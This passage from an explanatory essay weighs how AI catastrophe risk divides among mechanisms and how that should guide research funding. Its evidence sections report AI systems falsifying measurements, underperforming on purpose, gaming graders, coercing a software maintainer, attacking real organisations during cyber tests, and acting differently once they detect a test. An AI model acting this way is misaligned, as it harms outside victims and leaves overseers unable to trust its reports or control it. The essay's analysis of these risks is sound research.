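|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Strong deceptive alignment appears early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
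| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalize dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | None |

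Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to adopt, but they share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same basic way of building models. Scientist AI and amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but cost much more. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering because, for each condition in the table except dangerous generalization, at least one of the two methods resists it. Nobody yet knows whether the two are compatible, or whether debate works in practice.

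The ratings are rough. Dung and Mai's table lists amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in their discussion that systems working on different subtasks might deceive and collude. Techniques that share a weakness also may not fail together. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception but miss different lies, so using both would still help. Dung and Mai don't measure how often the techniques fail together, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

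Software experiments give some evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents running 23 models produced 48 versions of the same program. The versions shared many failures. The paper also cites findings that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. These results are about ordinary errors, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment, but they give reason to doubt that one model will reliably catch another's faults.

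Shared failures have opposite effects on the individual risks and on their sum. Suppose two threats, a deceptive model and a group of colluding models, are both certain to arise. Each has its own two safeguards, which each fail 10% of the time.

| | Chance that each threat gets through | Sum of the two | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four safeguards fail independently | 1% | 2% | 1.99% |
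| All four fail in the same conditions | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Shared safeguard failures make each threat ten times as dangerous, but they also make the threats succeed on the same occasions, so adding up their risks gives twice the true total. A forecaster who assumes that safeguards fail independently will greatly underestimate each risk, while one who allows for shared failures but then adds up the risks will count many catastrophes twice.

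### Ways to count the shared cases

The simplest approach is an exclusion clause, like those the 2020 survey attached to some of its scenarios. In the 20-point example, a clause that removes every case involving misuse from the misalignment category gives misalignment 8 points and misuse 12. The reverse clause gives misalignment 16 and misuse 4. Both sets add up to 20, and respondents can apply the rule easily, but whoever writes the clause decides which mechanism looks larger.

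Under a primary-cause rule, respondents assign each shared case to whichever cause they consider more important. People who expect the same catastrophes could therefore give misalignment anywhere from 8 to 16 points. They may also favour the last step before the harm, as people do with the light switch.

Overlapping probabilities preserve more information. Respondents estimate the probability of a catastrophe that involves misalignment (16 points), one that involves misuse (12), and one that involves both (8). The total is then 16 + 12 − 8, or 20 points. The Delphi study had no joint estimates, which is one reason its 24 figures can't be combined into a total. Respondents also need to say how many of the 8 points are for catastrophes that require both causes and how many are for those that either cause could produce alone, because the three estimates would be the same in both cases.

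With that extra answer, every case falls into exactly one class. Suppose a respondent gives 8 points to misalignment alone, 4 to misuse alone, 5 to cases that require both and 3 to cases where either is enough. These add up to 20. Removing misalignment would prevent 13 points (8 + 5), and removing misuse would prevent 9 (4 + 5). *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* takes a similar approach in epidemiology, dividing cases among classes of sufficient causes so that the weights add up to 100%. The drawback is that the number of classes grows quickly. Three mechanisms can combine in seven ways and five in 31, even before considering which causes were necessary, so the method suits a few broad mechanisms better than a list of 24.

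Causal diagrams can represent chains and shared causes as well as overlaps. A researcher draws an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects, estimates the strength of each link, and recalculates the risk with one or more causes removed. Ferguson and colleagues did this for stroke, using data from patients and healthy people in 32 countries, but warned that the results are only as good as the assumed diagram, which must include every important common cause. Researchers have no comparable data on AI catastrophes, so nearly every number in such a diagram would be a judgement. Drawing these diagrams would take too long for a survey of hundreds of people, but it could help two researchers who disagree about the risk from deception see whether they differ on how often systems deceive, how well testing works, or whether a race would weaken testing.

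## What do experiments and real incidents add to expert opinion?

Researchers can observe some of the steps that might lead to an existential catastrophe from AI, though not how often AI causes one. Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, based about 60% of her view of AI risk on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, according to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. She considered the evidence strong for specification gaming, weaker for goal misgeneralization and quite uncertain for power-seeking. Experiments and incidents in 2025 and 2026 have since added a good deal of evidence.

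A finding should raise the estimated risk from a mechanism only if the finding is more likely when the mechanism is dangerous than when it isn't. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that advanced systems will scheme, and an experiment produces a result that is twice as likely if they will scheme as if they won't. The estimate should rise to (0.20 × 2) / (0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 1), or 33%. If the result was equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 20%, even if the result looks alarming.

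### Specification gaming

Specification gaming clearly happens, so another example should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, but evidence that it leads to worse behaviour should. In 2025, for example, Anthropic found that when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, its misbehaviour spread well beyond coding.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a newer experiment. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage cheating. They then gave this version and eight ordinary Claude models a task they could solve only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The version trained to cheat attacked the copy in 38% of runs, with a margin from 26% to 52%, while the ordinary models never did.

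The cheating version appeared aligned in tests where it had no obvious grader to satisfy. Anthropic also found no sign that it sought reward beyond the task at hand, so the experiment did not produce a schemer with long-term plans. But it showed that flawed rewards can make a model willing to attack outsiders. This is a reason to attribute more of the catastrophes that a survey might list under AI takeover to specification gaming, without lowering the estimate for takeover itself.

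### Goal misgeneralization

The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, such as the coin-collecting agent, date from about 2022 and involve simple systems. Krakovna noted that they show only behaviour. The agent acts as if it had the wrong goal, but nobody has shown what goal, if any, it represents internally.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for one particular wrong goal in large language models, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to tell apart from a helpful one, since both behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards coding style A and the developer prefers style B. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They then measured how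 far the model sided with the grader:

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader rewards A − rate of style A when the grader rewards B

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader against the developer's wishes. The researchers applied the test to successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap grew during training, while the model's response to other authorities changed much less. At the late stage, the model's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. As a check, the researchers tested an open model that others had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

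The study is good evidence that current models can learn an unintended goal, but it isn't clearly a case of goal misgeneralization. Under DeepMind's 2022 rule, the result would count as specification gaming if the grader made errors during training. The test also can't distinguish a model that wants the reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, and it doesn't show a model acquiring undesirable long-term goals. The study therefore justifies raising the estimate for misalignment as a whole more than the estimate for goal misgeneralization.

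What a model's training text says about AI is another cause of misalignment, and it has no obvious place on most lists. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The stories added to the training text covered situations similar to some of these scenarios but not to the rest.

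| Training text | Misaligned choices, similar scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The harm from stories about misaligned AI is doubtful, because the effect didn't carry over to other scenarios and disappeared after further training. The benefit of the positive stories was much larger and lasted. Models at this stage learn to predict text and receive no reward for completing tasks, so neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralization describes what happened. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and small models, so it is weak evidence about catastrophe. But forecasters who divide misalignment between only two technical causes should leave some probability for others.

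### Deception

Models can deceive people, and they do it more often when their instructions stress a goal. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks in which honest measurements would reveal a breach of regulations. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model falsified the measurements 3.4% of the time with a weakly worded goal and 21% with a strongly worded one. GPT-5 also sometimes underperformed on purpose so that nobody would remove its capabilities, but it deceived less often than o3.

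Much of the model's motive in these tests came from its instructions rather than from a long-term goal of its own. The GPT-5 results therefore support only one part of the case for deceptive alignment, the claim that a model will deceive when deception serves its goal.

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely later. They noticed this while reading transcripts of ordinary tests, which did not mention training, and nobody had asked the model to think about it. A model would need this kind of reasoning to protect its goals from change by behaving well in training.

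In the published examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted. The examples lacked the remaining requirement for scheming, a harmful goal worth hiding. Højmark and Newman suspect that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and speculation about graders during training. If they are right, the training pressures that produce cheating could also teach a skill that scheming requires. The report should raise estimates for deceptive alignment, because a necessary ability appeared without anyone trying to produce it. How much it should raise them depends on how hard one thinks it is for a model to acquire a harmful goal.

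Some of the worst AI behaviour outside tests has been quite open. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. This was open coercion, so a count of deceptive incidents would not include it.

### Value drift

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal, then exposed them to competing goals or had them temporarily pursue another goal as a means to the first. They measured how far each agent departed from its normal behaviour over runs of more than 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Every agent they tested tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period in surroundings that pushed against its original goal. The agents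 drifted partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the run.

In the later trading experiments, newer models mostly held to their goal, which seems reassuring about drift. However, Menon and colleagues point out that models' inability to stick to a goal for long has also limited the danger from deception and manipulation. A scheming model is much less dangerous if it forgets its plan after a few hours. Better goal retention could therefore lower estimates of the risk from value drift and raise those for deceptive alignment. The case for drift across generations still rests mostly on argument.

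### Misuse

Some real incidents are clearly misuse because people intended the harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that the company detected and stopped. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to target about 30 organisations and left 80% to 90% of the tactical work to the model. Because people chose the targets, this case is much easier to classify than most failures of autonomous systems.

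Capable tools have since become easier to obtain. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced the first model with that ability. In simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison because it competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI. However, a US government testing centre published its own assessment and also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable model with openly available weights.

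These findings are about what attackers could do, not a new attack. They also apply to defenders, who had used Anthropic's earlier model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. On balance, they are a reason to raise estimates of the probability of a damaging cyberattack, and therefore of misuse's share of disasters that cost $100 billion. They support a smaller increase in misuse's share of existential catastrophes, because it is less clear how a cyberattack would permanently end humanity's prospects.

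### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

Real incidents involving autonomous models can be much harder to attribute. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The company found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A search of about 481 million transcripts later confirmed a fourth case and found no others as serious.

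Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The outside company that built the tests had left them connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened without this human error.

Every prompt also told the model, falsely, that it had no internet access, and none listed the systems it was allowed to attack. A model relying on these prompts had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

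The models also discounted evidence that the briefing was wrong. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

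The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. At one point in the run, when given stronger signs that its target was real, Mythos 5 said it might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, yet it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only a plain statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it immediately in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns in between. This resembles goal drift, since the model's own recent activity influenced it more than its instructions did.

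In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. An unreleased research model checked its surroundings at length and decided it was on a complete replica of the internet. It stopped when it discovered its error, but in most replays it carried on.

Anthropic changed its assessment of the incidents as it learned more. In July, it called them closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models were misaligned in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions and pursued the task recklessly. It considered the incidents serious, but found no goals beyond the assigned task, no concealment and no new kind of misalignment. Someone compiling a list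 of AI incidents in August might have attributed these entirely to human error, but a month later would have included misalignment.

The later verdict fits DeepMind's 2025 distinction between mistakes and misalignment better, at least for Mythos 5, because the 79% result suggests that the model could have worked out that its actions were harmful.

Anthropic also traced part of the problem to its own training decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and taught only one to accept failure when a task was impossible. It released the version without this training, partly because employees found it more usable and tests showed only a small difference in alignment. It now calls leaving out that training a mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe might see a structural cause in this choice, as they did in the Uber engineers' decision to switch off the emergency brake.

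| Contributing cause | Evidence that it mattered | Category it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection | Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented every incident | Human error |
| False briefing | A plain correction stopped Mythos 5's original plan | Human error |
| Safeguards switched off for testing | Filters on a released model would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth | Testing policy |
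| Discounted evidence and recklessness | In a replication, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, and two newer models in 31% and 33% | Misalignment |
| Missing alignment training | A version with more of it averaged 2.8 instead of 4.1 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning | Structural risk |

Several of these causes may each have been necessary, so no division of the blame among them would be uniquely correct.

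A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that models can behave this way without a misconfiguration that accidentally connects them to the internet. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* describes sustained action against real people and organisations. This occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

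Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was unsure when the agent in its test understood that its actions were real. AISI had also turned off some safety filters and had not told the models to avoid the internet. Together, the incidents are good evidence that a capable model can do serious damage by pursuing an ordinary task recklessly. They are much weaker evidence about scheming, because the models were trying to finish the exercise and did not hide what they were doing.

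### Why counts of failures are not shares of risk

The most common failure isn't necessarily the most likely to cause a catastrophe. If specification gaming occurred a million times a year and each case had a one in ten billion chance of causing a catastrophe, it would contribute about 0.01% to the annual risk. A single case of successful scheming with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would contribute 100 times as much. Incident counts show only how often a failure occurs, and nobody has data on how likely each case is to cause an existential catastrophe.

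The counts also favour visible failures such as cyberattacks, which leave victims and logs, over successful deception, which goes unnoticed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some system in use is already scheming, and an investigation finds nothing. If the investigation had a 90% chance of detecting a schemer, the estimate should fall to about 2%, but if it had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to 18%. A low number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that scheming makes up a small share of AI risk, unless the detection methods are good.

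### When models suspect a test

Models from several developers can recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. According to Ivanov, Apollo Research couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment and gave the model's strong awareness of testing as one reason.

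*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a deliberately tempting task in 34% of runs. When the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that its good scores on obvious traps partly reflect its ability to recognise them.

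Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better, so researchers can't correct for suspicion by simply raising the rates of harmful behaviour they measure. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obeying dangerous instructions. In Anthropic's replication, the two newer models did severe harm only when they correctly described the environment as fake, so their rates of 31% and 33% could be higher than in real situations. Real incidents avoid only part of this problem. In the Mythos 5 case, the model did real damage while it kept describing the internet as a simulation.

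## How should the shares guide research priorities?

How much money or effort a mechanism should get depends on how much risk the next grant would remove. That depends partly on the mechanism's share of the risk, but also on how hard the problem is and how much work people have already done on it. Even if a mechanism caused half of all AI catastrophes, work on it could be a poor use of the next million dollars if nobody knew how to reduce the risk.

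Soon after *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reported the results of a 2020 survey of safety researchers, a reader objected that knowing a probability of success isn't enough to decide whether to shut down AI research or fund more of it. The researchers who ran the survey agreed. They had wanted to know what respondents thought would go wrong, not which precautions they favoured, and hoped the answers would help people choose which scenarios to study further. The later Delphi study has the same limitation, because its experts did not rate how tractable each risk was.

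### The value of the next grant

A common way to estimate the value of a grant is to multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the forum entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in 2014. Applied to AI risk, it looks like this:

risk removed per dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

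Importance is the amount of risk that solving 1% of the problem would remove. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources, so it is high when few people work on the problem.

Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%. Half of it comes from misaligned systems and a tenth from people who use AI to seize power. A funder has $1 million to give to work on one of them. The spending and tractability figures are also invented:

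| | Misaligned systems | People seizing power |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk | 50% | 10% |
| Risk, in percentage points | 10 | 2 |
| Current yearly spending | $200 million | $10 million |
| Increase from a $1 million grant | 0.5% | 10% |
| Part of the problem solved per 1% increase | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk removed by the grant, in points | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The grant removes four times as much risk if it goes to the mechanism with the smaller share than if it goes to misalignment. Misalignment accounts for five times as much risk but has twenty times as much funding, so the grant increases its funding by a much smaller percentage. Either choice would remove the same amount of risk if misalignment were four times as tractable as the other mechanism.

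The advantage shrinks as the smaller field grows. If each 1% increase in spending keeps solving 0.1% of the problem, the advantage disappears when yearly spending on preventing seizures of power reaches $40 million. Another $1 million would then reduce the risk from either mechanism by 0.005 points. Spending on the other mechanism would be $200 million, five times as much, which matches the ratio of their shares. Under these assumptions, with equal tractability, dividing all the money in proportion to the shares is best. But the shares are the wrong guide to the next grant because current spending is so far from that ratio.

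The importance figure has to be the amount of risk that would disappear if someone solved the problem. A fair division of blame, such as the Shapley value, doesn't measure that. Neglectedness can also mislead. One reader of Christiano's 2023 figures suggested that lasting damage without a takeover, at 15%, might be a good target because so few people worked on it. Someone replied that such damage is probably much harder to influence than a takeover, because it would come later, after people had already been using superhuman AI labour.

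*Evaluation frameworks* therefore treats the three factors as a useful guide to how much good the next dollar or hour will do. When a funder knows enough about a project to estimate its effect directly, that estimate should override the average for its field. A crowded field may still lack an important tool, and there may be no project worth funding in a field where few people work.

### What would people in the field fund next?

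In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey that asked directly about priorities for additional work. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit for leaders in work on existential risk. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

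The respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. "Better futures" work, which aims to improve the long-run future rather than just prevent disaster, averaged +0.51.

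These scores don't mean that the respondents considered human takeover more likely than AI takeover. One said that all the problems deserved much more support, so the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted fewer resources for AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more for authoritarian takeover because the same agencies might help cause it. Both considered what other people would do, which a mechanism's share doesn't show.

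Respondents' views on misaligned AI depended on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who thought it had an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards less. The first group may think the work is more urgent, and the second may expect other people to make progress in the meantime, but the published results don't include their reasons. The overall average of −0.14 obscures this split. If the individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, its standard error would be 0.13, so the overall lean against misalignment work could easily be chance.

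Respondents to the survey also chose up to three fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Because the question was about additional resources, respondents could still think technical research deserved the largest total budget.

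### Criticisms of the summit survey

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and thought these guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers then gave the guests a reading list that included memos by prominent figures in favour of more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The critic thought the survey mostly amplified opinions that were already influential, and that it was misleading to present it as the consensus of the field's leaders.

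The summit's organiser accepted that the guest list leaned towards one community and that the agenda and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover. But the organisers had soon stopped choosing which memos to highlight and instead ranked them by attendees' votes. He thought many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data. He also said that part of the reason for the survey was that he had already heard disagreements about how to allocate resources.

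This reply weakens the complaint about the reading list more than the one about the guest list. Attendees may have already held the views in the memos they voted for, but their votes can't correct for how the attendees were selected. Another commenter named several schools of thought that the event might have missed, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee estimated that about half of these schools were decently represented. People outside these circles also take loss of control seriously. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 33% of respondents expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it. This was a forecast, though, and those respondents might not have agreed on what to fund.

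The critic also objected that "on the current margin" has two meanings. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, especially the neglected problems. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more money for one problem means less for another. The average of −0.14 for misaligned takeover could arise if half the respondents assumed a fixed budget and answered −1 because they had to cut something, while the other half assumed a growing budget and averaged +0.72. The score for human takeover is easier to interpret because it is clearly positive, which makes the problem a priority under either meaning.

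AI safety may also be short of talent rather than funding, as attendees who wrote memos for the summit broadly agreed. If so, a grant to hire researchers in one field may mostly draw them away from another. Unless the grant also trains new people, its effect is then the difference between what those researchers would achieve in each field.

### Which research looks both important and tractable?

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about specific kinds of technical research. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. For importance, experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million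 over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings to get a score for "promise". These are some of the results:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3 to 4 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
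| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of tests | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 6 to 7 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

The experts rated access control as important as tests for deception, but much less tractable. Securing AI systems takes a lot of engineering, and $10 million may not cover much of it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments and other large funders take on such work through larger, multi-year programmes. The best project for a small foundation may therefore differ from the best one for a government, even if they agree about the risk.

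Six of the ten most promising areas were ways to improve tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on the theory of machine learning generally ranked near the bottom, perhaps partly because of the two-year deadline. Theory that eventually makes alignment possible could be more valuable than a better test, but experts would have had to rate it lower if they expected little measurable progress in two years.

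The exact ranking is fragile. Only three experts rated the importance of predicting new capabilities, and if one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, that area would have fallen from first place to sixth. The high scores for monitoring agents and finding hidden capabilities are somewhat more reliable because more people rated them. Experts also chose which areas to rate. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether the experts favoured their own research.

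Multiplying these ratings also doesn't measure how much risk a grant removes. An expert who strongly agrees that work in one area would significantly reduce risk, and agrees about another, rates them 5 and 4, although the first might remove ten times as much risk. The survey also had no separate rating for neglectedness. The tractability question partly covers it, since an extra $10 million should achieve less in a crowded field, but an expert thinking only about technical difficulty could have overlooked how crowded the field was.

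The list left out governance, so the survey can't show whether money would do more good in policy work, as many summit respondents thought it would. The list also divides research by type rather than by failure mechanism. Tests for biological dangers mainly address misuse and tests for scheming mainly address misalignment, but predicting new capabilities could help with either. One respondent worried that such predictions could also help developers build more dangerous systems.

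### Can alignment research increase misuse?

Funding research that reduces risk from one mechanism can increase risk from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of AI would be very hard without some alignment. A dictator who wants an AI system to run a long campaign against opponents needs it to pursue his goals reliably. The methods that make a system predictable and useful to its operators could give him that reliability.

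The danger depends on the technique and on who has access to the model:

- Training on human or AI feedback makes models more helpful and honest, so a user who gets past their safeguards receives better assistance. The developers of AI feedback acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.
- Representation engineering, which changes patterns inside a model, can make it less honest or more inclined to seek power as easily as the reverse. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so the risk comes mainly from developers, thieves who have stolen the weights, and anyone who can download an open model.
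- Corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it, could also let a malicious owner redirect it.

Alignment can also help prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a highly capable agent might be good at resisting misuse if that were one of its goals. But users keep finding ways around refusals, which a small amount of further training can also remove. Developers also have commercial reasons to build assistants that do what customers ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most about partly successful alignment, in which a system is obedient enough to carry out a catastrophic plan but not robust enough to refuse it.

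They also distinguish static alignment, which matches the goals a person has now, from dynamic alignment, which follows those goals as they change. A dynamically aligned system is more useful to someone with a long and changing plan, including a criminal. A statically aligned system is harder to redirect, but becomes misaligned if the person's goals change. They don't claim to know which kind of alignment current techniques produce.

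The argument is most convincing when the alternative to an aligned system is one that nobody can direct. Funders face a different alternative, because current models already follow instructions well enough to be misused, as the espionage campaign of 2025 showed. Companies will also keep improving obedience because customers pay for it. The effect of alignment research on misuse therefore depends on the kind of research. A grant for detecting hidden goals might increase misuse very little, while one for making agents reliably obey their owners over several months might increase it much more.

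Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and consider only a few techniques. They don't estimate how large the effect is, but a simple calculation shows when it would matter. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from misalignment by a quarter and raises the risk from misuse by a tenth. The total risk is 20 points at first, with no overlap between the two mechanisms:

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Total |
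|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly misalignment, before | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Mostly misalignment, after | 9 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| Mostly misuse, before | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Mostly misuse, after | 3 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

The same technique lowers the total risk in one case and raises it in the other. Its effects cancel out when misalignment accounts for about 29% of the risk, because a quarter of 29% roughly equals a tenth of the remaining 71%. Here the shares determine whether the work does more good than harm.

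### Work that reduces several risks

Some precautions reduce both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these uniform improvements. Their best example is slowing a race between companies or countries, which would leave more time for all kinds of safety work. They also suggest requiring outside risk assessments before companies release a model, making companies liable for harm, and checking who their customers are.

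A funder needs to know much less about the shares to judge such work. A policy that cut every mechanism's risk by 1% would lower a total risk of 20% by 0.2 percentage points, however the risk was divided. To do as well, a project aimed at one mechanism would have to cut that mechanism's risk by 2% if the mechanism accounted for half the total, or by 10% if it accounted for a tenth.

Few broad precautions reduce every risk equally. Customer checks, for example, may stop some criminals but do nothing about a misaligned system inside a laboratory. International agreements to slow a race might reduce all the risks equally but could be very hard to achieve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think social measures have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, because society could do little once someone released a sufficiently powerful hostile system. A gradual takeover would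 leave more opportunities to intervene.

Among technical methods, they favour robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar conditions and under attack, and AI control, which limits the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. Robustness makes it harder for a criminal to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. But if developers give a robust system the wrong goal, they may find it harder to correct. Similarly, a malicious owner could use control methods to get useful work out of a system that would otherwise refuse or rebel.

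Social measures, too, can reduce some risks while increasing others. Publishing a model's weights gives criminals access to the model, and nobody can then ensure that every copy remains aligned. But it also helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few people to monopolise powerful AI. Someone mainly worried about bioterrorism and someone mainly worried about dictatorship could reasonably disagree about such a release, even though both dangers are forms of misuse.

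### Choosing between the decision rules

The simplest rule is to fund each mechanism in proportion to its share of the risk. This is a reasonable starting point for planning a whole field's budget without knowing which problems are more tractable. It is a poor rule for a single grant because it ignores what others already fund. If the shares came from a survey, splitting a category on the questionnaire can also raise its total share, and the rule would then give it more money.

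Funding whatever removes the most risk at the margin is the better rule in principle, but it requires estimates that funders rarely have. They may disagree about tractability as much as about the shares. Suppose two advisers are equally likely to be right about what the next grant would achieve:

| Risk removed by the grant, in points | First adviser | Second adviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
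| Alignment research | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
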